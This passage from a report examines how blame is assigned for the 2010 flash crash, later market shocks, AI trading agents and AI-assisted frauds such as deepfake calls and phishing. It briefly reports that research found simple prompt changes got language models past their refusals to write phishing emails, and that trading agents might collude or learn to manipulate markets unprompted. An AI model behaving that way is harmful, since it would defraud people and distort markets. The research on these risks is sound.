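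The timing weakens the claim that Navinder Sarao contributed to the crash. The steepest fall began at 2:41 p.m., a minute after he switched off his main program, yet the CFTC's own theory was that the E-mini usually recovered when he switched it off. He was still placing some of the smaller false orders, but most of any effect he had must have come from his earlier activity, which may have discouraged buyers in the two hours before the crash.

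### An estimate that was too small

The government's expert was Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley. His affidavit supported the claim that layering moved prices, but Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, thought its numbers undermined the case. Pirrong blogs as the Streetwise Professor, and his *A Matter of Magnitudes* (The Professor, 2015) sets out two of Hendershott's estimates.

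Hendershott first measured the average price change over the five seconds after the sell and buy sides of the order book were very unequal. Even for the largest imbalances, it was about 0.06 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). He then used a statistical model in which orders and prices can affect each other over time. In that model, an order to sell 1,000 contracts at the fourth to seventh best prices moved the price by roughly 0.3 basis points, or about a seventh of a tick.

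If the effect grows in proportion to the order, Sarao's 3,600 layered contracts would have moved the price by about 1.1 basis points. Adding the 32,046 contracts in his smaller orders brings the total to about 11 basis points, assuming that cancelling them undid none of their effect. That is roughly a fiftieth of the E-mini's fall of about 510 basis points between 2:32 and 2:45. Pirrong also noted that Hendershott gave estimates only for orders in general, not for Sarao's own, and relied on "the regulators" for the link to the crash.

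Court findings from 2016 suggest a slightly larger effect. On average, the E-mini dropped by more than one tick, or a little over two basis points, while Sarao's program was running, usually for about seven minutes. Some of that drop may reflect his timing, since a trader who expects a fall has a reason to switch on a program that profits from one. The agricultural economist Paul Peterson also inferred a small effect from Sarao's profits. In *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (2015), he calculated that on most of the days he examined, Sarao made about one tick or less per contract. Peterson found it hard to see how someone with so small an effect could have set off the crash.

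These estimates describe ordinary conditions, but the market at 2:40 was highly unusual. An order that normally has no visible effect might matter more when few buyers are left. Pirrong accepted that this was possible in theory but thought nobody could ever prove it, and he compared the claim to blaming a hurricane on one particular butterfly.

None of this made Sarao's conduct legal. As Peterson points out, the law on manipulation sets no minimum effect. Sarao could be guilty of distorting the price by a single tick, which is much easier to prove than that he helped cause the crash.

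### Two arguments in his favour

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the claim against millisecond-level records of the E-mini order book and concluded that the crash would probably have happened even without Sarao. When their draft appeared in January 2016, he was facing up to 380 years in prison, according to Gandel (2016), in *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn’t Cause the Flash Crash*.

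They confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash at prices well away from the best offer, where Sarao placed his. But on various sample days, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the best price had little or no relationship with later prices, and the effects they did find were minuscule. They also simulated a sale like Waddell & Reed's in a market like that afternoon's, and it produced a crash without any important news. If the sale and the market conditions were enough, the crash would have happened without Sarao.

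The argument has a weak point. His orders made up a quarter of the visible sell orders at that time, so an explanation based on "prevailing market conditions" might include him without naming him. Aldrich and colleagues respond with their evidence about distant orders, which mostly answers this objection if those orders had the same small effect on 6 May as on other days. The simulation shows that a sale like the fund's could have been enough to cause the crash, but not that it did, and the researchers acknowledge that other explanations fit the data. They also compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, another stressed day with similar message traffic and a similar price path that afternoon but no sudden collapse, which suggests that stress alone was not enough to cause the crash.

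The second argument is about foreseeability, which courts consider alongside the but-for test. It would hold even if the first argument failed. Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen that his trading would have such an effect. The CFTC's own evidence supports this, since he used the program on at least 442 days and nothing like the flash crash happened on the others. He intended to move the price a little, many times a day, and it would be hard to show that he intended or expected more.

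They leave open the possibility that some trading programs were watching for imbalances deep in the order book, and that Sarao's orders persuaded the programs' owners to leave the market. Researchers do not have those programs, so the mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post". That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence for the claim. Many other events that afternoon are also possible causes that cannot be ruled out. For example, Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed from about the time the crash began. Recovery started once the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. The delays might have frightened buyers away, or heavy trading might have caused the delays, and the researchers had not yet worked out which. If the labels helped, the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than regulators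 gave it.

### The settlement and the sentence

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and settled the civil case. The CFTC announced the settlement in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He had to give up about $12.9 million in profits, pay a penalty of about $25.7 million, and never trade on American futures markets again.

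The settlement required Sarao to admit every allegation in the CFTC's complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) records that his actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". It also cites the regulators' preliminary report of May 2010, according to which an imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which in turn contributed to the crash. So Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance, but the report doesn't estimate his part in the loss of liquidity or the crash.

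An admission of this kind is strong evidence of what he did, because he knew what orders he had placed and why, but weak evidence of what caused the crash. He was no better placed than anyone else to know the cause, no trial tested the admission, and he had agreed not to publicly deny any part of the CFTC's account.

In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced Navinder Sarao to a year of home detention, with no prison time beyond the four months he had already spent in a British jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of his cooperation and his autism, so the sentence doesn't indicate how much of the crash anyone thought he had caused.

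### Why the official account changed

The 2010 staff report was meant to explain a market failure and prevent another, so it described a sequence of ordinary decisions that combined badly. The prosecutors who brought charges in 2015 had to show that a particular person broke the law. Selling a large number of contracts with a crude algorithm is not a crime, and Waddell & Reed does not appear to have faced any charge. But Sarao had deceived other traders, and his emails showed that he meant to.

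The evidence had also changed. Aldrich and colleagues note that the 2010 reports gave only summary figures for the order book, which did not accurately show the imbalances that the government later attributed to Sarao. By 2015, the prosecutors' consultants had traced his orders one by one, using the code that identifies each trader to the exchange. But the CME had some warning of his conduct before the crash, because it had asked him in March 2009 about large orders that he placed and then cancelled before the market opened. A letter from the exchange on the subject is dated 6 May 2010.

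A specific ban on spoofing took effect in July 2011, so the CFTC's spoofing charge covers only the period from then on. For the day of the crash, the CFTC relied on the older offence of manipulation, which requires proof that Navinder Sarao created an artificial price.

The 2015 account added a cause to the 2010 account without retracting it. The 2010 account starts at 2:32, when the fund began to sell into a market with few buyers. The 2015 account starts more than two hours earlier and attributes some of the pressure on that market to Sarao's orders. Both could be true, but newspapers turned "contributed to" into "caused", and Peterson quotes a headline that blamed the crash on a "guy trading at home". The consent order's findings about 6 May then left out the fund's sale. The government did not estimate, in either complaint or in the consent order, how far the E-mini would have fallen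 without Sarao's orders.

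## How was blame divided in later market shocks?

In market shocks after the 2010 flash crash, officials charged hackers with breaking into a news agency's account and fined two trading firms for weak controls. They did not calculate how much of any price move the hackers or firms had caused. Journalists, traders and fund managers argued about that, usually with far less data than investigators had for 2010.

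### Explosions that never happened

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. According to the Press Herald, the Dow Jones index lost 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes. Oil prices also fell and gold rose. The S&P 500 fell by 0.9%, temporarily wiping out $136 billion in share value, according to The Week.

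The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12 p.m. Its White House reporter, Julie Pace, told journalists at the daily briefing about the hack, and the president's spokesman said he had just been with Obama, who was fine. Shares recovered within minutes.

Eric Hunsader of Nanex, the market data company, thought that people had made the first sales and that programs that follow the market had then joined in. Gandel (2013) reports in *Tweet Retreat* that Hunsader found high-frequency trading firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds. Hunsader was a critic of high-frequency traders, so he had no obvious reason to clear them of starting the selling.

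Rogow (2013) gave the opposite account in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*. He wrote that a program searching for words like "explosion" and "White House" had set off the selling, and that a small firm could have run it. He presented this as known, but regulators had not identified the firm. The two outside experts he named worked for companies that built trading software or helped traders use social media, so both had a commercial interest in the subject.

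The 15-second delay fits either account. A person can read a tweet and sell in that time, but so can a slow program at a firm that doesn't compete on speed. Whoever sold first, software made the fall steeper. Carrier Management (2013) describes how automatic stop-loss orders, which sell once a price drops to a set level, added to the selling while trading firms withdrew their offers to buy. Some firms' programs didn't join the selling, because their designers had required confirmation from other sources and none came.

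The Week summarised commentators who thought the "real culprit" was high-frequency trading, not the hacker. The hacker's tweet clearly passes the but-for test, but nobody has shown whether the fall would have been smaller without the fast traders. American prosecutors did not have to settle the matter, because the charges were for hacking and did not depend on who had sold the shares. The Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists the tweet among the acts of a group that supported the Syrian government. Two of the accused were still at large in 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018), and a third had pleaded guilty to related crimes.

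### A tariff pause, two days early

On Monday 7 April 2025, American shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. That morning a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, whether the president would consider a 90-day tariff pause. Hassett answered, in effect, that the president would decide. Shortly after ten o'clock, accounts on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. One account, Walter Bloomberg, had hundreds of thousands of followers but no connection to the Bloomberg news agency.

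The broadcaster CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner at about 10:15, and Reuters published it a few minutes later, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down 4.7% early in the session, rose to a gain of 3.4%. Some of that recovery may have come before the headline, so the full swing probably overstates its effect. Within about half an hour of the first posts, the White House had called the story fake news, and the gains disappeared. The index closed 0.2% lower.

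No regulator seems to have published a breakdown of who bought first. The posts looked like the headlines that news agencies send to traders, so a person or a news-scanning program could have acted on them. The newsrooms' decisions are easier to trace. CNBC explained that it had aired unconfirmed information while chasing news of the market's moves, and Reuters withdrew its story and apologised. CNBC's explanation suggests the jump in prices made the claim seem more newsworthy, and the broadcast then gave traders another reason to buy.

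Waiting for a second trusted source had protected some firms in 2013, but that safeguard might have failed here, because a program would have found CNBC and then Reuters repeating the same claim. The two outlets enlarged the audience and also removed a reason for doubt. They deserve some blame for that, since a phone call to the White House would have exposed the error.

Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, though not China, so investors who had bought on the false headline were wrong mostly about the timing. The S&P 500 rose by 9.5% after the announcement.

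### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how a mistake in installing software led to the loss, which did not involve false news.

Knight was updating its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and never tested whether the function still worked.

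In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg on customers' orders and kept sending new ones long after it had filled the originals. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

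Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

The SEC found that in 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and "contributed to" price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight had more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC noted that some other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones. It did not estimate what prices would have been without Knight, and its volume figures don't measure how much of each price change Knight caused.

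Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to a record kept by NYU Law. The SEC's main charge was that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to have reasonable controls on their access to markets. The rule was adopted six months after the flash crash. The SEC wrote that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It did not name the technician, and it described several earlier decisions by the firm that had made one person's mistake so expensive.

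### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. A data feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the one figure the trader checked on the screen read −58,000,000, which looked right.

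A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A second box gave the total value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority shows what remained of the order at each stage.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
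| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Order created by the mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after automatic blocks that the trader could not override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Little of the total reached the market because the algorithm spread its sales over the day and further controls suspended most of the orders. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The desk covering for absent colleagues had 284 alerts about the orders on its system but failed to pass them on, while its staff phoned other desks to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed the mistake on a risk screen at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing it.

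The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) calls the trader's input mistake the "immediate cause" of the error, but both regulators concentrated on the firm's failings. Citigroup's New York desk had had a block on the total value of an order since 2013, but its London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire order. This conclusion is unusually well supported because Citigroup was already using the control in New York.

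Neither regulator offered a similar counterfactual for the price fall. The FCA wrote that the sales had "coincided with" the drop and treated the drop as one sign of how serious the breach was. It calculated the fine from £480.8 million, the revenue since 2013 of the desks that used the faulty system. It took 15% of that, reduced the result by 45%, mainly for the firm's repairs and cooperation, and then by another 30% for settling early. The fine would have been much the same if panic selling by others had caused half of the fall.

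This is a sensible way to run a penalty system. A regulator can prove from a firm's own records that a control was missing, whereas dividing responsibility for a price fall requires an estimate of what everyone else would have done. It also puts the duty on the party best able to prevent a repeat. But a reader can't infer from either firm's fine how much of a price fall that firm caused, and neither notice describes the other sellers on 2 May 2022 as people who made choices.

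### Chinese funds and the falls of July 2026

The swings in Chinese technology shares in July 2026 did not come from a faulty server or a mistyped order. The shares had risen steeply in the first half of the year and turned down on 1 July. On 9 July the STAR 50 index of technology companies gained 8.41%. Four days later, 187 shares fell by the maximum that the exchanges allow in a day, and on 21 July the index gained 10.73%.

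Many people blamed quantitative funds, which trade by computer model. *跌停潮之后* ("After the wave of limit-downs", 2026), an analysis in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报), sets out both sides. The critics included an economist, a listed-company executive, and managers of funds that choose shares by human judgement. They cited estimates that quantitative funds held 2% to 3% of the market's tradable value but accounted for 30% to 40% of daily trading. They argued that when many of these funds use similar models, they all sell at once.

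Large quantitative funds replied that their programs have no emotions and buy when panic pushes prices too low. They said their programs also took part in the rebounds, so nobody should blame the programs for the falls while crediting people with the recoveries.

Both sides had interests to protect. Managers who pick shares themselves compete with quantitative funds for clients, and they would find it more comfortable to blame losses on a market distorted by machines than on their own bad choices. Company executives would rather blame trading programs than their own results. The quantitative funds had faced special rules since July 2025, including extra reporting and different fees for high-frequency trading, and had good reason to fear further restrictions.

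The critics' main figure shows that the funds trade a lot, but as in the flash crash, high volume need not mean heavy net selling. The newspaper cites two figures to argue that quantitative funds were not the only sellers. On 7 July, large investors withdrew a net 10.3 billion yuan from electronics shares. From 13 to 17 July, trading seats reserved for institutions appeared more than 900 times on the exchanges' lists of unusually active accounts, more than the brokers usually associated with quantitative funds combined. This evidence is suggestive at best. Data companies usually identify "large investors" by the size of their trades, which would miss a program that splits its orders, and appearing on a list does not show how much anyone sold.

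Falls in other countries' markets are better evidence of what started the decline. South Korea's main index fell by almost 10% on 23 June, and American chip shares began to drop at about the same time. On 2 July, Meta announced that it would rent out spare computing power, which investors took as a sign that the boom in AI infrastructure was peaking. Chinese quantitative funds can hardly have caused all of that. They could still have sped up the fall in China, and the newspaper concludes that they made weeks of decline happen in a few days.

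Its explanation is that each fund has a risk system separate from its trading model. The model may give a signal to buy after a sharp fall, but the risk system forces the fund to sell once its losses reach a limit. One fund protects its clients by selling this way, but when dozens with similar limits do so in the same hour, the market loses the buyers it was relying on. This also answers the funds' claim that they stabilise the market, since a program without emotions can still have a stop-loss rule. If programs did help drive the rebounds, that suggests they amplified both falls and rises. Only account-level trading records could show how large the effect was, and neither side produced any.

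### AI agents that react alike

Regulators expect AI agents to make this problem worse. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in April that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly. In her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she warned that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. Seers (2026) of Reuters reported the speech as a possible change of policy, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

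Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

An invented example shows why blame would be hard to place. Fifty firms use agents built on the same model, and one headline leads each agent to sell 1,000 contracts. The market collapses if sales exceed 30,000. If any one firm had stayed out, the others would still have sold 49,000, so no firm passes the but-for test. Under the looser test for overdetermination, all fifty firms count equally as causes, because each firm's sales were a necessary part of a group of 31 firms large enough to cause the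 collapse.

Regulators who took the same approach as they did with Knight and Citigroup might find nothing wrong, because every firm may have tested its agent, limited its orders and watched it properly. The sales were dangerous because so many firms used the same model, and perhaps only the model's supplier knew how many did. A firm that knew its rivals used the same model would have a weaker excuse, since it could have foreseen that they would all sell together.

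In 2024, Hall warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading agents went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. This would make someone answerable for each agent, but not for the combined effect of agents that each behaved as intended.

Blame for deliberate manipulation could be just as hard to assign. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, who argue that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Prosecutors had Navinder Sarao's emails as evidence of his intent. If AI agents developed such a strategy without being told to, there might be no such emails, and the investors they exploited would be making many of the trades that moved the price.

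Breeden suggested studying market-wide safeguards, such as a switch that stops all trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. Such a switch would shift some responsibility to whoever operates it. If it failed in a crisis, an exchange or a regulator would be responsible for that failure, rather than a trading firm.

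## Who is responsible when fraud uses AI?

In the market cases, regulators could usually name the firm whose system had gone wrong. A fraudster has often disappeared with the money before anyone notices, so the victim, the banks and the other companies involved argue over who should bear the loss. If the fraud used AI, they may also ask what the company that made the tool should have done.

In a typical case, an employee follows instructions given in a director's cloned voice and sends an urgent payment to the account of a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on, knowingly or not. Each party could have stopped the fraud at a different point.

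| Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Tool maker | Refused to clone a voice without its owner's consent |
| Fraudster | Not attempted the fraud |
| Telephone or social network | Blocked a false caller number or a fake profile |
| Employee or customer | Checked the request through another channel |
| Payer's bank | Held back an unusual payment and asked about it |
| Money mule | Refused to move money for strangers |
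| Recipient's bank | Frozen the account after an earlier report |

Even the mule may be a victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a case from March 2025 in which a pensioner in Missouri sent $1.3 million for a property to a fraudulent account. The account's owner had fallen for a different scam and been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the account. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. None of these events depended on whether the fraudsters had used AI.

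Tool makers can only block misuse they recognise. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran popular safety filters on conversations from romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money. The filters detected none of them, probably because most of the messages would be harmless in another conversation.

### The Arup payment

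In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Police told AFP they received the report on 29 January, after 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Arup identified itself as the victim in May. It confirmed the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, MyJoyOnline reported.

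Most of the other details come from Baron Chan, a senior police officer, who must have relied heavily on the employee's account. The employee received an email, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a "confidential transaction". Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside after the call. According to Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*, Chan said everyone else on the call was fake.

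The details of this account are uncertain. An early report by The Guardian (2024) described Chan as "speculating" that the fraudster had used AI. Police said the fakes came from past video conferences, according to Construction Management's *Arup victim of multimillion deepfake scam*, while Business Insider mentions publicly available video and audio. News reports also disagree about whether the employee was a man or a woman. Police had arrested nobody by May 2024, so no suspect had explained how the call worked. Arup and its employee also look less careless if the fake was very good. Arup's confirmation supports the central claim, but nobody has shown publicly how realistic the call was or whether the fake colleagues could answer questions.

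If the account is right, the fake call passes the but-for test, because the email alone had not convinced the employee. The lack of an independent check passes it too. The employee discovered the fraud about a week later by contacting head office, and doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the entire loss.

The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million and went to five local accounts. A company can guard against this kind of fraud by requiring approval from a second person who was not on the call, by phoning the supposed requester on a known number, or by delaying large payments to new accounts. Published reports do not show which of these controls Arup had, whether anyone else approved the transfers, or whether the banks asked questions. Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised, but the fraudsters did not need to break into them if they could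 persuade someone with authority to pay.

It is hard to blame the employee much, because most people in early 2024 would have treated seeing and hearing several colleagues as a check. The South China Morning Post also reported that Hong Kong police had never seen a fraud of this kind. Arup's responsibility depends on whether its procedures let one deceived person move that much money.

### A president's voice in New Hampshire

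On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, obtained emails and payment records and took part in an interview with the man who had commissioned the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) therefore contains much better evidence of who did what than anything published about Arup.

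| Party | Part in the calls | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, political consultant | Wrote the script and chose the voters and the false caller number | $6 million FCC fine; acquitted of state crimes |
| A magician from New Orleans | Made the audio for $150 | No FCC penalty recorded |
| ElevenLabs, voice software company | Supplied the cloning software | No FCC penalty recorded |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life, related calling companies | Placed 9,581 calls | Orders to stop such calls |
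| Lingo Telecom, telephone carrier | Put a number of the calls onto the network | $1 million settlement |

Kramer emailed the script to the magician at 8:57 on a Saturday morning and had the audio by 10:13. He told the calling company to display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name. She had received eleven calls from strangers by about eight that Sunday evening. Kramer later said he had acted deliberately and wanted to show that AI needed rules.

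Kramer also said that the magician had not known how he would use the recording. But the magician had the script, so he knew he was fabricating the president's words, and he could have asked who would hear them. ElevenLabs supplied a general tool and, as far as the order shows, did not know about this use. The UK taskforce's comparison with knife manufacturers would favour the company, unless its safeguards were plainly inadequate.

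The case against the carrier, Lingo, was about checking callers. American carriers must attach a statement to each call about whether the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. The FCC accused Lingo of sending the calls without appropriate statements and first proposed a $2 million fine, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024). Lingo replied that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules, Fortune (2024) reported. Lingo had not produced the calls, but the charge was about the statements attached to them. It settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

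#### A fine, an acquittal and a lawsuit

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false caller ID number with intent to defraud and cause harm. That offence does not depend on what a call contains, so he could have committed it using a human impersonator. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It did not have to show that anyone stayed at home on election day. Kramer never contested the fine.

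The Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* reports that New Hampshire's attorney general brought 26 criminal charges against Kramer. The charges were for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict may reflect that argument or some other doubt. Kramer admitted his part in the calls, so the acquittal does not mean he was uninvolved.

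The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire also sued Kramer and others in federal court. The acquittal did not settle that case, because civil claimants need to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. The magician said in a sworn statement for the case that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the call.

The regulator, the jury and the civil court decided different questions about the same calls. Kramer's $6 million was based on the number of calls and Lingo's $1 million was negotiated, so the amounts do not mean that Kramer caused six times as much harm as Lingo.

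### Britain's equal split

In Britain, payment firms now bear the loss from many frauds, whoever made the mistake. In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money to an account the fraudster controls. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR (2026)). Before that, reimbursement depended on a voluntary code.

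The rule covers payments within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. Firms may deduct up to £100, and may refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies to vulnerable customers. Firms rejected about 3% of claims in the first year because the customer had not taken enough care, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. Arup could not have used the scheme even if its employee had worked in London, because the company is too large.

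Suppose a customer ignores three warnings from her bank and sends £10,000 to a money mule, whose own bank opened the account without proper checks. Each bank pays £5,000, and would pay the same if the sending bank had given no warning and the receiving bank had checked everything. The rule splits the loss without measuring how much of it each bank caused, unlike an American jury that assigns percentages of fault. It assigns no share to the social network that carried a fake advert or the company whose software cloned a voice. The use of AI in the fraud does not affect whether a claim succeeds.

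The regulator chose the split because firms that share the cost have a stronger reason to prevent scams, as the PSR's *The story so far* explains. Early data showed no spike in claims, though some critics had expected one once customers knew they would get their money back.

Victims recover more money. In the first year, firms returned 88% of the money that customers lost and claimed, up from 66% in the same period a year earlier, according to the PSR's *One year on*. The rate was still 88% at the end of March 2026, when the total had reached £316 million (Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026)).

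It is harder to establish whether the rule reduces fraud. An independent evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics put the fall in fraud at £73 million, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Yet reimbursements reached their highest quarterly level, £72.6 million, in the first three months of 2026. Both figures can be right because the evaluation covers only the first year and counts scams when they happened, whereas the regulator counts claims when firms close them. Frontier Economics also warns that victims had not yet reported many of the longer-running scams when it collected its data in December 2025, so its estimate of the fall may shrink.

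### What AI adds

Kramer could have hired an impressionist. The script, the list of voters and the false number would have been the same, and the calls might have been nearly as convincing. AI's marginal contribution to a fraud is the extra harm it adds over the best method available without it:

marginal contribution = harm with AI − harm from the best method without AI

Unlike a simple but-for test, this measure accounts for other methods the fraudster could have used. In New Hampshire it was probably small, because the voice clone mainly saved time and money. At Arup it may have been large, since the employee had already doubted an ordinary email from the fraudsters, and actors could hardly have impersonated several colleagues on video.

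A single fraud case rarely shows what the fraudster would have done without AI, so researchers have run experiments on phishing, in which an email tries to get the reader to click a harmful link. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to the recipient.

### Phishing experiments

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people had designed using rules about what makes a message credible. The human-designed emails did about twice as well. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* and found that the two kinds of email did equally well. A journal published that work in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest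 comparison of personalised emails, on the staff of a German university, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

| Year | Recipients | Generic emails | Targeted, by people | Targeted, by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 2026 | 7,741 | 4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

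The tie in 2024 is weak evidence that AI had caught up. Each group had about 25 people, so one extra click changed the rate by four percentage points, and a result of 54% would fit a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the AI tool searched the web for each person's projects and colleagues and wrote each person a separate email. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click.

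Heiding and colleagues showed that software can do much of the work of phishing. Their tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants. The models never refused to research a target, and simple changes to the instructions got around their refusals to write phishing emails.

Czybik and colleagues gave the human writer and the AI the same information. They found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 staff and sent personalised emails only to people in that group. One experienced researcher wrote to 100 of them, spending at most five minutes on research and two on writing per email. Locally run AI models wrote to 3,310 others for about $0.03 each. The human emails got more than twice as many clicks per recipient. The human click rate is uncertain because there were only 100 recipients, but even the bottom of its likely range, about 16%, is well above 10%.

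The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the generic emails went to staff who had no public information about them, and those staff clicked less. About 600 people who did have public information about them also received a generic email. Averaged across the subgroups, about 7% of them clicked if AI had written it and about 5% if a person had. Compared with those rates, AI personalisation multiplies the click rate by about one and a half or two, but the groups were small, so the multiple is uncertain.

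#### From click rates to marginal contribution

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI adds. Suppose an attacker wants to reach the 3,310 people who received AI-written personal emails.

| Method | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Personal emails by AI to everyone | 331 |
| Personal emails by a person to 100, generic emails to the rest | about 185 |
| Personal emails by a person to everyone | about 800 |

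Without AI, an attacker who can spare only a day or two would use the second method, so AI adds about 146 clicks. An attacker willing to spend about 386 hours writing by hand would get about 470 more clicks that way than with AI. AI can therefore add a lot to one fraudster's results and nothing to another's, depending on how much labour each could otherwise put in. Click rates don't measure that labour.

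Other experiments suggest that AI matters less when nobody personalises the emails. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested about 9,000 staff at an American university. It found AI-written emails about as effective as those by communications professionals, and better when the message referred to current events. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, generic AI emails did no better overall than generic emails by people.

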